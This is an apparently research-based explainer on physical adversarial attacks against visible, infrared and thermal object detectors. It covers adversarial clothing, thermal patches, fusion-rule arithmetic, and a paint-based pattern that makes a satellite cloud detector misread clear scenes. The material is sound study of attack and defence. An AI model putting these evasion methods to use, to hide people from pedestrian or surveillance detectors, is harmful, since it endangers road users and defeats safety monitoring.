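# Physical attacks on multispectral perception: do more spectral bands protect autonomous systems?

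## How multispectral perception works and what a physical attack on it is

Multispectral perception combines cameras that record several ranges of wavelengths, usually visible light and one or more kinds of infrared, with learned models that find and classify objects in the images. Vehicles, drones, surveillance systems and satellites use it because each range carries information that the others lack. For example, a thermal camera shows a pedestrian on an unlit road, and a near-infrared image helps a farmer tell a healthy crop from a stressed one.

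A physical adversarial attack changes an object or a scene so that a learned model misreads what its sensors record. Typically, a printed pattern on a shirt makes a person detector miss the wearer. Most published attacks target ordinary colour cameras, and engineers commonly assume that a detector with a second sensor is harder to fool, because one object would have to work on both sensors at once. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that the security of such detectors has received little attention because of this assumption. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reports mixed evidence on models that combine several kinds of input, mainly images with text. Some papers found that the combination resists attacks, while others found that it fails when the attacker manipulates all the inputs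 together. NIST lists testing such models as an open challenge.

### From visible light to heat

A spectral band is a range of wavelengths that a sensor records as one channel. Human eyes respond to wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a colour camera divides that range into three broad, overlapping bands (red, green and blue). In daylight, the camera records sunlight that surfaces reflect. A surface's reflectance is the share of light it reflects at a given wavelength, and it depends on the surface's material. NASA Earth Observatory's *Seeing the Light* gives the example of chlorophyll, which absorbs red and blue light and reflects green and infrared. A material's spectral signature is the curve of its reflectance plotted against wavelength.

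Near infrared lies just beyond red, at wavelengths people cannot see, but a camera records it as reflected sunlight, just as it records visible light. Materials can look different at these wavelengths. NASA's *Reflected Near-Infrared Waves* explains that a leaf that looks green to the eye is bright in near infrared because its inner layers reflect that light. Water absorbs near infrared and looks dark. Moisture matters even more in short-wave infrared, which has longer wavelengths, so wet soil darkens there, and cloud, snow and ice, which all look white to the eye, can be told apart. Fresh basalt and asphalt look alike in visible light but reflect different amounts of infrared. A camera with only a few bands can therefore record two different materials as identical, an effect called metamerism, when a camera with more bands would distinguish them.

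Thermal infrared works differently. At these wavelengths most of the radiation comes from the objects themselves, which is why a thermal camera needs no lamp and no sun. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface radiates:

M = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with an ideal radiator at the same temperature. A camera picks up only part of this radiation, but a surface still looks brighter if it is warmer or has a higher emissivity. If two patches are both at 300 kelvin (27 °C), one with an emissivity of 0.95 and the other 0.90, the second radiates as much as the first would at about 296 kelvin, so it appears some four degrees cooler. This calculation leaves out heat from the surroundings, which low-emissivity surfaces reflect. That reflection cancels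 the contrast in a room where the walls are at the same temperature as the patches, but not under a cold sky.

The white areas of a black and white print on a shirt reflect most of the visible light, and the black areas reflect very little. In near infrared the print may survive or fade, depending on how the inks reflect beyond 700 nanometres, so an attacker has to consider the choice of materials. A thermal camera measures emitted radiation instead. It records the print as an almost even grey, because the black and white areas are at nearly the same temperature and ordinary inks and fabrics have similar, high emissivities. Strong sun may leave a faint trace, since dark areas absorb more light and warm up a little. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that an attacker cannot print a thermal image.

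The ranges in the table follow NASA Earth Observatory's *Observing in Infrared*, though the exact boundaries vary slightly between sources. The detector materials come from *Hyperspectral Sensors and Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 review of spectral cameras for cars by Shah, Li and colleagues.

| Band | Wavelengths (nm) | Radiation recorded | What it shows well | Typical detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
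| Visible | 400–700 | Reflected | Colour, fine texture | Silicon |
| Near infrared | 700–1,100 | Reflected | Plants, shorelines, detail through haze | Silicon, with falling sensitivity |
| Short-wave infrared | 1,100–3,000 | Mostly reflected | Moisture, ice against cloud, rock types | Indium gallium arsenide |
| Mid-wave infrared | 3,000–5,000 | Mostly emitted, at night | Fires, sea temperature | Cooled indium antimonide |
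| Thermal infrared | 8,000–15,000 | Emitted | Differences in temperature and emissivity | Vanadium oxide, without cooling |

### A pixel as a list of numbers

A learned model receives an image as a grid of pixels, where each pixel is a list with one number per band. On a scale from 0 to 255, a leaf in a colour photograph might have the values (50, 90, 40) for red, green and blue. With a near-infrared band added, its values might be (50, 90, 40, 210), while green-painted metal could share the first three numbers and differ in the fourth. A thermal camera provides one number per pixel, and its images have less fine texture than colour photographs.

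Multispectral cameras record a few separate bands, typically 3 to 15 according to Shah and colleagues, often with gaps between them. Hyperspectral cameras record many adjacent narrow bands, so each pixel holds a nearly continuous spectrum. Hyperspectral City, a dataset of driving scenes, has 128 channels between 450 and 950 nanometres, each about four nanometres wide. A million-pixel image with 128 channels has 128 million values, compared with three million for a colour photograph of the same size.

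More bands do not necessarily provide more varied evidence. All 128 channels in Hyperspectral City record reflected light within the range that a single silicon sensor can detect. A system with only three colour bands and one thermal band measures both reflected light and heat.

### One pedestrian, three kinds of fusion

Silicon does not respond to thermal infrared, so a thermal band normally requires a second camera with its own lens and viewpoint. A pedestrian crossing a dark road may be dim in the colour image and bright in the thermal one. Combining data from the two cameras is called sensor fusion. The models in this field are mostly object detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

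In early fusion, software first shifts and stretches the two images until the pedestrian covers the same pixels in both. It then stacks their channels, giving each pixel four numbers, and passes the stack to one detector. If the images are misaligned, the numbers for one pixel combine the colour of the pedestrian's coat with the temperature of the road behind. In *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) wanted to spot drones with a standard three-channel detector, so they replaced the blue channel with the thermal one, which added a sensor without increasing the number of bands.

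In mid fusion, each image first passes through its own layers of the network. These layers turn the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that mark edges, shapes and textures. For the pedestrian, the colour layers produce a few weak edges and the thermal layers produce a strong upright shape. The network then combines the two sets of maps by stacking or adding them, and the remaining layers use the combined maps to predict whether a person is there.

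Late fusion runs two complete detectors and uses a rule to merge their results. If the colour detector finds a person with a confidence of 0.35 and the thermal detector finds one with 0.92, the rule might average the coordinates of the two boxes, giving more weight to the more confident one. Because the rule combines only finished boxes, the images need not match pixel by pixel. De Zan and colleagues found that early fusion performed better on aligned images, while late fusion remained usable when the frames did not line up. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a visible and a thermal detector simply run side by side.

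The merging rule strongly affects which attacks are easier. If the system accepts a person reported by either detector, an attacker must defeat both to hide a pedestrian but needs to deceive only one to plant a false one. A system that requires both detectors to agree is harder to fool with a false pedestrian, but it misses a real one whenever either detector fails.

### From a sticker on a table to clothing

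Research on adversarial examples began with digital changes to image files, often too small for people to notice. A digital test inserts the attack into recorded or rendered images, while in a physical test researchers make a real object and record it with real sensors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, describes the physical attacker as someone who controls objects in the surroundings but has no access to the sensors or the data inside the system. A physical attack has to work despite changes in light, distance, angle and camera quality, which tiny pixel changes rarely survive.

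An early physical attack, in 2016, used printed eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that an attack be hard to see. An adversarial patch is a bounded surface pattern computed to make a model err. The image classifier VGG16 classified the team's photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker of the patch lay beside the banana, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. In digital tests, the researchers placed patches of various sizes at random positions in 400 images per size. A photograph of a real toaster was far less effective than the patches, so resemblance to a toaster cannot explain the effect.

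A classifier gives one label to a whole picture. A detector has to locate every object, and in a video it has another chance to detect them in each frame. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) cites earlier work in which attacks on classifiers did not fool two common detectors in their standard configuration. Attacks designed for detectors soon followed. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), stickers fooled YOLO v2 in 85% of the frames recorded in a laboratory and 63.5% of those recorded outdoors. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch that hid the person carrying it from a YOLO detector.

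The patterns also spread to larger surfaces. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists vehicle coverings from 2018 and T-shirts and cloaks from 2020. Other researchers laid printed sheets on car roofs to mislead detectors that work on aerial images. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues used a hand-held board in what they believed to be the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a garment that looks ordinary in visible light. The thermal detector YOLOv9 missed its wearers in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors.

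### Hiding an object and creating one

Attacks on detectors have two main aims. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. A creation attack makes it report an object that is not there. Names vary between papers, with pairs such as "hiding" and "appearing" or "disappearance" and "creation".

Hiding a real object and creating a phantom one pose different dangers. A car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, and a car that detects a phantom may brake for no reason. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that a hidden person triggers no alarm, while ghost objects flood operators with false alarms. In late fusion, adding a second sensor can make one of these attacks harder and the other easier, depending on how the system merges detections, so results about hiding don't show whether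 the sensor protects against phantoms. Most trials with visible and thermal cameras test attacks that hide people.

### Attack success rate and its baseline

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model makes the error that the attacker intended. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on camouflage against person detectors, uses a simple version for hiding attacks on video:

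attack success rate = 1 − (frames in which the detector finds the person ÷ all frames)

An attack's measured success depends on what counts as a detection. Researchers set a minimum confidence score and a minimum overlap between the predicted box and the true one, calculated as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Zhu and colleagues required a confidence of 0.6 in their visible-thermal trial, while *DisPatch* (2025), a paper on defences, required more than 0.9. Both set the minimum overlap at 0.5. A person boxed correctly with a confidence of 0.75 would therefore count as detected in Zhu and colleagues' trial but as hidden in *DisPatch*.

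Detectors also miss people who aren't disguised. In the visible-thermal trial, five volunteers walked in front of both cameras, and the researchers took 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos. Depending on the detector, people were missed in 61.2% to 79.2% of cases when they wore the adversarial clothing and in 9.4% to 19.6% when they wore ordinary clothing. In the digital version of the experiment, detectors missed people in ordinary clothing in only 0.2% to 0.4% of cases, so comparing the physical results with the digital baseline would overstate the garment's effect.

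The success rate can be corrected for objects that the detector would have missed without the attack. If b is the miss rate for unaltered objects, then (success rate − b) ÷ (1 − b) estimates the share of detectable objects that the attack hid. For the mid-fusion detector in the trial, the success rate was 76.5% and b was 19.6%, which gives about 71%. Wei and colleagues build the correction into their definition by counting only objects that the model recognised before the attack. This works well in digital tests, where the same image can be run through the model with and without the attack. Nobody can film the same moment with and without the garment, so a physical trial needs separate footage of unaltered objects under matching conditions.

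This baseline matters most when comparing systems with different numbers of bands. A second sensor may help a detector find people in general, which would lower an attack's raw success rate even if the attack itself were no weaker.

Another control is an object of the same size without the computed pattern. In the 2021 thermal test, the board lowered the detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, by 34.48%. A blank board lowered it by 14.91%, more than two fifths as much, presumably because it covered part of the body. With the 2026 thermal garment, the pattern accounted for a larger part of the effect. Randomly placed patches reached 26.53% indoors, compared with 80.11% for the computed layout.

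Small samples make such comparisons uncertain. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. If 18 of 20 trials succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Thousands of video frames provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. A missed frame also does not always matter in use, because many systems track people over time. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that a tracker may recover a person whom the detector briefly lost.

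### What an attack costs the attacker

An attack on a visible-thermal detector may succeed as often as an attack on a colour camera but be much harder to carry out. The difficulty depends on what the attacker must know, what materials the attack needs, how large and how conspicuous it must be, and how limited the viewing conditions are in which it works. An added band protects a system to the extent that it makes the same success above the baseline harder to achieve in at least one of these five respects.

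Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the model, though they may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical and white-box tests useful as a worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box access to their own model to compute a pattern and hopes it works on another model.

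When a system uses several sensors, an attack's success can also depend on whether the attacker knows the type of fusion. In digital tests by Zhu and colleagues, a pattern computed against an early-fusion detector hid people from a mid-fusion detector in 99.0% of cases, from a late-fusion detector in 11.2%, and from separate visible and thermal detectors in 1.0%. A pattern computed against all these types together hid people in 76.4% to 99.0% of cases from four detectors that the researchers had not used to design it. Keeping the type of fusion secret therefore gives limited protection against an attacker who prepares for every type.

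Materials include labour and skill as well as money. The 2021 thermal board cost less than five US dollars. A thermal garment by members of the same group took seven people 15 days to make, according to Zhu and colleagues, who designed its 2026 successor partly to reduce that effort.

Size is the share of the object, or of the image, that the attack must cover. When Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a phone app whose model they had not used to design it, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. For the thermal board, doubling the patch's side length in a digital test increased the loss of average precision from 64.12% to 95.42%.

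Conspicuousness depends mainly on whether people notice the attack. Wei and colleagues describe a conflict between effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions, and they give the thermal board their lowest score for stealth. A garment that looks normal to passers-by scores better, even if it stands out in another band. How much conspicuousness matters to an attacker depends on whether anyone is watching. Brown and colleagues note that many models run without a human check, and that people who notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

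An attack's viewing conditions are the distances, angles, light and cameras for which it works. A 2020 adversarial T-shirt worked only from the front. Some flat patches against visible-thermal detectors work within about 30 degrees of head-on and at three to six metres. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues filmed their clothing from all sides at two to fifteen metres. Time of day and place also matter in the thermal band, where the same clothes gave different images by day and night, and indoors and outdoors.

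## What theory predicts when bands are added

In theory, adding a band should make a model easier to fool if the attacker can edit the image file, because every pixel then has one more number to alter. But it should make the model harder to fool if the attacker has to build an object, because the object can produce only the combinations of band values that real materials produce. The effect depends on how many of the bands the attacker can set and whether they can set each one separately.

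### Why more inputs help a digital attacker

A digital attack usually has a budget, ε, which limits the size of the change to the image. Researchers measure that size in different ways, called norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it also depends on how many numbers the attacker alters.

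Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that a network's vulnerability grows with the square root of its input dimension, the count of numbers it receives. They start from a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, engineers usually set the weights at random with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the sum in a steady range however many inputs there are. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative one by ε. All d contributions then push the sum in the same direction, and it shifts by about

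ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

Random noise of the same size shifts the sum by only about ε, because most of the contributions cancel out.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and a 13-band image of the same size has 13,312. The attacker can shift the neuron's output by about 55ε in the colour image and 115ε in the 13-band image, so the ten extra bands make the possible shift about 2.1 times as large.

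Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth holds for a wide class of standard networks, but only before training. For trained networks they relied on experiments. They enlarged the 32-pixel-wide photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset to as much as 256 pixels wide by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks at each size. Accuracy on images that had not been attacked stayed the same, while vulnerability kept rising with √d. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, weakened the effect. Strong enough adversarial training nearly eliminated it, but also began to reduce accuracy.

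Copying pixels adds inputs without adding information, whereas a thermal band adds both. A further experiment came closer to the thermal case by comparing about 80,000 larger photographs, in 12 classes, with shrunken copies of them. With adversarial training, networks balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the originals. Extra inputs that carry real detail can therefore be worth having, at least for a model whose training includes attacks.

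Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, trace adversarial vulnerability to inputs that carry little or no information. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but they estimate that the images vary in only about 13 to 38 independent ways. Most combinations of pixel values never occur in the data, so training does little to determine how a model responds to them. The researchers proved that, for a two-layer network, the change per pixel needed to cause an error shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two numbers widens. They also trained larger networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The number of independent ways in which the images varied hardly changed with resolution, and all the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those with higher-resolution inputs were easier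 to attack.

By this argument, a camera with 128 narrow, adjacent channels gives a digital attacker many ways to attack. Neighbouring channels record nearly the same values, so training images almost never contain a pixel that is bright in one channel and dark in the next, but the attacker can write such a pixel into the image file.

### What real materials allow

A printer with four inks can adjust at most four ink amounts at each point of a pattern, and those amounts determine the reflectance at every wavelength. If the camera has 13 bands, the attacker therefore cannot choose all 13 values freely. Most materials also have smooth reflectance curves, so sharp jumps between adjacent narrow bands are hard to produce.

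How much an added band restricts the attacker depends on metamerism, in which materials with different spectra produce the same sensor readings. Suppose a sensor has two bands. The first adds up the light from wavelengths 1 and 2, and the second adds up the light from wavelengths 3 and 4. One material reflects 20%, 40%, 30% and 30% at the four wavelengths, and another reflects 40%, 20%, 10% and 50%. Under even light, both materials give 60 in each band, so the sensor cannot distinguish them. A third band that responds only to wavelength 2 would record 40 for the first material and 20 for the second.

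*Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses spectra measured at 31 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. A colour camera reduces the 31 values to three, which leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without changing the colour. Any spectrum S is a sum S* + B, where S* determines the colour and B has no effect on the camera. Multiplying B by any number α gives another spectrum, S* + αB, with the same colour, as long as no value falls below zero.

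One example is a photograph of a real and a fake red pepper. A point on one pepper has the red, green and blue values (86, 21, 10), and a point on the other has (86, 21, 8), although their measured spectra differ substantially at the red end. A network trained to reconstruct spectra from colour images predicted almost the same spectrum for both. Training cannot teach a network to recover a difference that the camera did not record, unless something else in the scene reveals it.

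To make one material pass for another, an attacker has to match the three numbers a colour camera records, and each additional band can add another number to match. An extra band can also help the attacker, because two materials that look the same to people (metamers) can form a pattern in a band that only the sensor records. This makes the attack less conspicuous.

A match may also fail when the light changes. *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild* (Foster, 2025) summarises earlier simulations of a shift from bluish to reddish daylight in 50 scenes. Roughly 1% to 10% of the surface pairs that had matched to a human observer no longer matched after the shift. Foster's own study used spectral images of 18 outdoor scenes in Portugal, recorded from about a minute to more than four hours apart. With real changes in light, including moving shadows, about 6% to more than 60% of matching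 pairs no longer matched. These figures concern human colour vision, but a camera's band readings also depend on the light. An attacker who relies on an exact match may therefore be limited to a narrow range of weather and times of day.

#### Correlated bands and independent ones

Not every band adds a full condition to the attacker's task. In *Multisensor Analysis of Spectral Dimensionality and Soil Diversity*, Sousa and Small (2018) compared same-day pairs of images of California's Great Central Valley from an aircraft sensor with 181 usable channels and a satellite sensor with six bands. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the original bands with uncorrelated combinations ranked by their share of the variance in the image. The top three combinations accounted for 97% of the variance in the 181 channels and 99% in the six bands. The channels fell into three or four groups,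 corresponding to visible light, near infrared and two ranges of short-wave infrared.

If a surface matches its surroundings in one channel, it will usually nearly match them in the neighbouring channels of the same group. Going from six bands to 181 therefore makes a physical attack much less than 30 times as hard. Variance is an imperfect guide, however, as Sousa and Small acknowledge. A mineral may absorb light in a narrow range that identifies it but accounts for very little of the variation in an image. According to *Effect of Spatial and Spectral Scaling on Joint Characterization* (2023), estimates of the number of dimensions with unique information in such detailed spectra range from the twenties to more than 100. A model that uses these narrow features could detect a paint that matches only the broad shape of a leaf's spectrum.

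Thermal bands are much less predictable from reflected light. Researchers describe the number of independent variables in an image as its intrinsic dimensionality. For an ordinary colour photograph it is at most three, as Physics Today's *The many dimensions of Earth's landscapes* explains. Cawse-Nicholson, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality in Combined Visible to Thermal Infrared Imagery*, counted the dimensions that stood out from noise at Cuprite, a mineral-rich site in the Nevada desert:

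| Channels | Number of channels | Independent dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected light | 224 | 24 |
| Thermal | 202 | 20 |
| Both together | 426 | 38 |

If the two sets did not overlap, the total would be 44. The observed total was 38, so the thermal channels added 14 dimensions to the 24 in reflected light. In a journal article of the same title, Cawse-Nicholson, Hook and colleagues (2019) conclude that the two ranges carry almost entirely different signals at this site. A volcanic scene in Hawaii gave less consistent counts, with 46 dimensions in reflected light, 70 in thermal and 50 in both together. The team notes that volcanic scenes are often noisy. All these counts come from landscapes seen from the air, so they are only a rough guide to clothing or vehicles.

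A pattern designed for a colour camera will rarely also work on a thermal one, which is the main reason to expect protection from a thermal band. But a surface's colour does not dictate its temperature, so an attacker who can control both can add a thermal pattern that need not spoil the visible one. Near-infrared reflectance, by contrast, depends on the same inks as the visible print, so adding a near-infrared band makes the visible pattern itself harder to design.

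### When the attacker controls only some of the inputs

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured what happens when an attacker can change only part of a model's input. One of their reasons for asking was that an attacker may have better access to some sensors than to others. They found that attack success rises with a single quantity:

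ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q)

Here X is the whole input, V is the part the attacker controls, and "dim" counts the independent numbers in each. The norm p that limits the change determines q through 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the maximum norm, p is infinite and q is 1, so the quantity is the budget multiplied by the share of the input the attacker controls. For the Euclidean norm, p and q are both 2, so the quantity is the budget multiplied by the square root of that share.

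The researchers derive the formula from a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b from an image x and chooses between two labels according to whether the result is positive or negative. To change the label, the attacker has to push the result past zero. The smallest change that does so has the size

|w·x + b| / ‖w_V‖_q

where w_V contains only the weights of the inputs the attacker controls, and ‖ ‖_q measures their combined size. If V is a random selection, this combined size is on average (dim V / dim X)^(1/q) times that of all the weights. A smaller share gives the attacker less weight to work with, so the change has to grow in proportion.

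In the largest experiment, the team attacked ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Each image contained 150,528 numbers, and the attacker could alter only a random share of them. The success curves for different shares nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled the attack budget as the formula requires. Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST showed the same pattern. The pattern held less well when the limit applied to the sum of all changes (p = 1).

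Attack success fell sharply only when the controlled share dropped below about 10%. That threshold depends on the budget, since in the formula a larger budget can make up for a smaller share. The success rates also include images that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack. ResNet50 classified about 73% of the validation images correctly, so the curves start at roughly 27%.

#### Three bands out of 13

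Suppose a model uses 13 bands and the attacker controls three of them across the whole image. The controlled share is 3/13, or 23%, well above the range where success fell sharply. To match an attacker who controls all 13, this attacker needs a change 13/3 ≈ 4.3 times as large under the maximum norm, or √(13/3) ≈ 2.1 times as large under the Euclidean norm.

Both factors can describe the same attack. If every band has equal weight, an attack that changes only three of the 13 bands must change each one 4.3 times as much to have the same effect as changing all 13. The Euclidean norm grows by less because the other ten bands no longer contribute to it.

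These factors compare two attackers of the same 13-band model, but a designer considering adding ten bands to a colour camera needs to compare the old model with the new one. The single neuron described earlier gives a rough comparison. Its weights have a typical size of 1/√d, so under the maximum norm, an attacker who controls k of n bands shifts the neuron's output by an amount proportional to k/√n.

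| Attacker controls | k/√n | Effect compared with the colour camera |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 bands of a colour camera | 1.73 | 1 |
| 3 of 13 bands | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 6 of 13 bands | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| 7 of 13 bands | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| All 13 bands | 3.61 | 2.08 |

In this simple model, the ten added bands halve the power of an attacker who can reach only the original three and double the power of one who can reach all 13. An attacker must reach at least seven bands to gain power from the addition. The two predictions at the start of this section are compatible because they describe attackers who can reach different numbers of bands.

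The share of the input that an attacker controls also depends on the area covered. A patch that fills 10% of the image and affects three of 13 bands controls only 2.3% of the input. Under the maximum norm, its changes must be about 43 times as large as those of an attack on the whole input. An attack that needed only two steps on the scale from 0 to 255 would then need about 87. Physical patches can work from a small share of the input because they make changes this large, which people can easily see.

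#### Where the formula may fail

Godfrey and colleagues picked the controlled inputs at random across pixels and colour channels. Real attackers control particular bands, and a model may rely on some bands much more than on others. For the linear classifier under the maximum norm, the size of the change an attacker needs depends on the controlled bands' share of the total weight. If the three visible bands carried half of that weight, the changes would have to be only twice as large, not 4.3 times. If they carried 10%, the changes would have to be ten times as large. That share depends on training, so the number of bands alone doesn't determine how much protection they give. The next section covers experiments with cloud detectors for satellite images that vary the bands directly.

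The tests also used only classifiers of digits and colour photographs, and all the attacks were digital. A pedestrian detector that uses aligned colour and thermal images may respond differently.

The formula also fits physical attacks imperfectly because it assumes that the attacker can set each controlled number freely and leave the rest of the input unchanged. An attacker using a printed pattern can do neither, because the inks tie the visible bands together and also alter near infrared. That unplanned change may weaken the attack or, by chance, strengthen it. Haldar and colleagues distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not, but this is different from distinguishing possible objects from impossible ones. A real object made of an unusual material can have a spectrum that is absent from the training data. Physical limits therefore remove many of the digital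 attacker's options, but not all of them.

### Combining two detectors

The formula best fits early fusion, where one model receives all the bands as a single input. In late fusion, the protection depends on the rule for merging the separate models' outputs, and a short calculation shows how large the effect is.

Suppose that an attack hides a person from the visible detector in 60% of cases and from the thermal detector in 60% of cases, and that the two failures are independent. If an alarm from either detector is enough, the person escapes only when both fail:

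0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%

If both detectors must agree, the system finds the person with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The attack succeeds in 84% of cases, so the system is easier to evade than either detector alone.

The figures are reversed for false objects. If an attack can make each detector report a phantom 60% of the time, it succeeds in 84% of cases when either detector alone can raise an alarm, and in 36% when both must agree.

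| Rule | Hiding attack succeeds | Creation attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 60% | 60% |
| Either detector may raise an alarm | 36% | 84% |
| Both detectors must agree | 84% | 36% |

The choice of rule also affects errors when nobody is attacking the system. If each detector raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, independently of the other, the either-detector rule raises one in almost 2% of them. The rule that requires agreement raises one in only 0.01%, but it misses more real people. A designer who uses the either-detector rule to protect pedestrians must accept more needless braking.

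Adding a third detector and taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If an attack defeats each of three detectors 60% of the time, independently, it defeats at least two of them, and therefore the majority vote, 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than it defeats a single detector. Voting improves on a single detector only if each detector withstands the attack more than half the time.

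Other systems average the confidence scores of the two detectors. With a threshold of 0.5, a thermal score of 0.92 and a visible score of 0.05 average 0.485, so the system misses a person the thermal camera detected clearly. An attack on one sensor can thus defeat the whole system even though the other sensor works well.

#### Why a cross-band attack changes the result

The 36% figure depends on the detectors failing independently. An attacker who targets both bands tries to make both detectors fail at the same time. For example, a garment might fool both detectors whenever its wearer faces the cameras and neither at other times. If the wearer faces the cameras in 60% of frames, both detectors fail together in 60% of frames instead of 36%, so the second detector adds no protection against hiding.

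In general, if each detector fails 60% of the time, they can fail together in anywhere from 20% to 60% of cases. The low end requires the detectors to compensate for each other's failures as far as possible. If r is the correlation between the failures, the chance that both fail is

0.36 + 0.24r

At a correlation of 0.5, the attack hides the person in 48% of cases. When both detectors must agree, the same correlation lowers the attack's success rate from 84% to 72%, which is still higher than against one detector alone.

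Detection can fail in both bands at once even when an attack was not designed to work across them. A distant pedestrian is small in both images, and a parked car blocks the view of both cameras. Detectors trained on the same scenes may also share weaknesses. Multiplying attack success rates measured separately in each band is therefore likely to make a fused system look safer than it is.

Adding a band helps most against an attack on a single sensor. A printed shirt might hide its wearer from the visible detector 60% of the time, while the thermal detector misses people 10% of the time with or without the shirt. If these failures are independent, the either-detector rule would miss the wearer only 6% of the time. A cross-band attack that raises the thermal failure rate to 60% and makes both detectors fail at the same moments would raise the combined miss rate back to 60%. Physical trials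 would need to record both bands simultaneously to measure how close an attacker can come to this worst case.

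## Computer experiments that change the number of bands

Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, came close to directly testing whether extra bands hinder an attacker who has to build an object. They computed separate attacks on three-band and 13-band versions of a model, using only colours that real paints can produce.

### A painted pattern that passes for cloud

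The target was a copy of CloudScout, a small neural network designed for the European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 satellite. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any moment, and a satellite can transmit only a limited amount of data. CloudScout therefore labels each image on board as cloudy or clear, and the satellite sends down only the clear ones. An attacker who made a clear scene look cloudy would stop the image from reaching the ground.

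Du and colleagues trained their copy of CloudScout on images from Sentinel-2A, a European satellite that records 13 bands from visible light to short-wave infrared. Like the original, the copy used only three of them: a violet-blue band intended for measuring haze, a blue band and a near-infrared band. It labelled 95% of its test images correctly.

The attack placed a pattern of 100 by 100 pixels in an image of 512 by 512, covering 3.8% of the area. Each of its pixels had a value in all 13 bands. To keep these values realistic, the researchers measured the reflectance of 80 exterior paints, converted each measurement into 13 band values, and allowed only mixtures of these 80 paints. They computed the pattern with full knowledge of the detector, using 2,000 clear scenes, and tested it on 400 others.

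The researchers chose scenes that the detector had already labelled clear, so accuracy without the pattern was 1.00 and every later error counts as a success for the attack. With the pattern, accuracy fell to 0.19, so the detector labelled 81% of the clear scenes as cloudy.

In the final stage of training, an image counted as cloudy only if clouds covered at least 70% of it. A pattern that fills less than 4% of the scene so does more than imitate a cloud that size. However, the paper reports no control with a plain white square or a random arrangement of paints, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the computed design.

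### What realism cost the attacker

The researchers repeated the attack with different limits on the pattern. The table gives the results for the three-band detector on the 400 test scenes.

| Limits on the pattern | Accuracy on clear scenes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Any value in any band | 0.03 | 97% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 0.12 | 88% |
| Mixtures that stay close to a single paint | 0.19 | 81% |
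| As above, and resembling hills in visible light | 0.28 | 72% |
| As above, but resembling desert | 0.37 | 63% |

Each limit weakened the attack, but none came close to stopping it. Restricting the attacker to the 80 paints weakened it by 16 percentage points. Evidently, three numbers per pixel are not hard to match with that many paints.

Concealing the pattern reduced the attack's effectiveness by another 9 points against hills and 18 against desert. Concealment was possible only because the detector used near infrared as well as blue. The pattern could look like a hillside to a person and still differ from one in a band that people cannot see. Here the infrared band helped the attacker, as metamerism suggests it can. Du and colleagues judged the concealment from sample pictures and did not test it on human observers.

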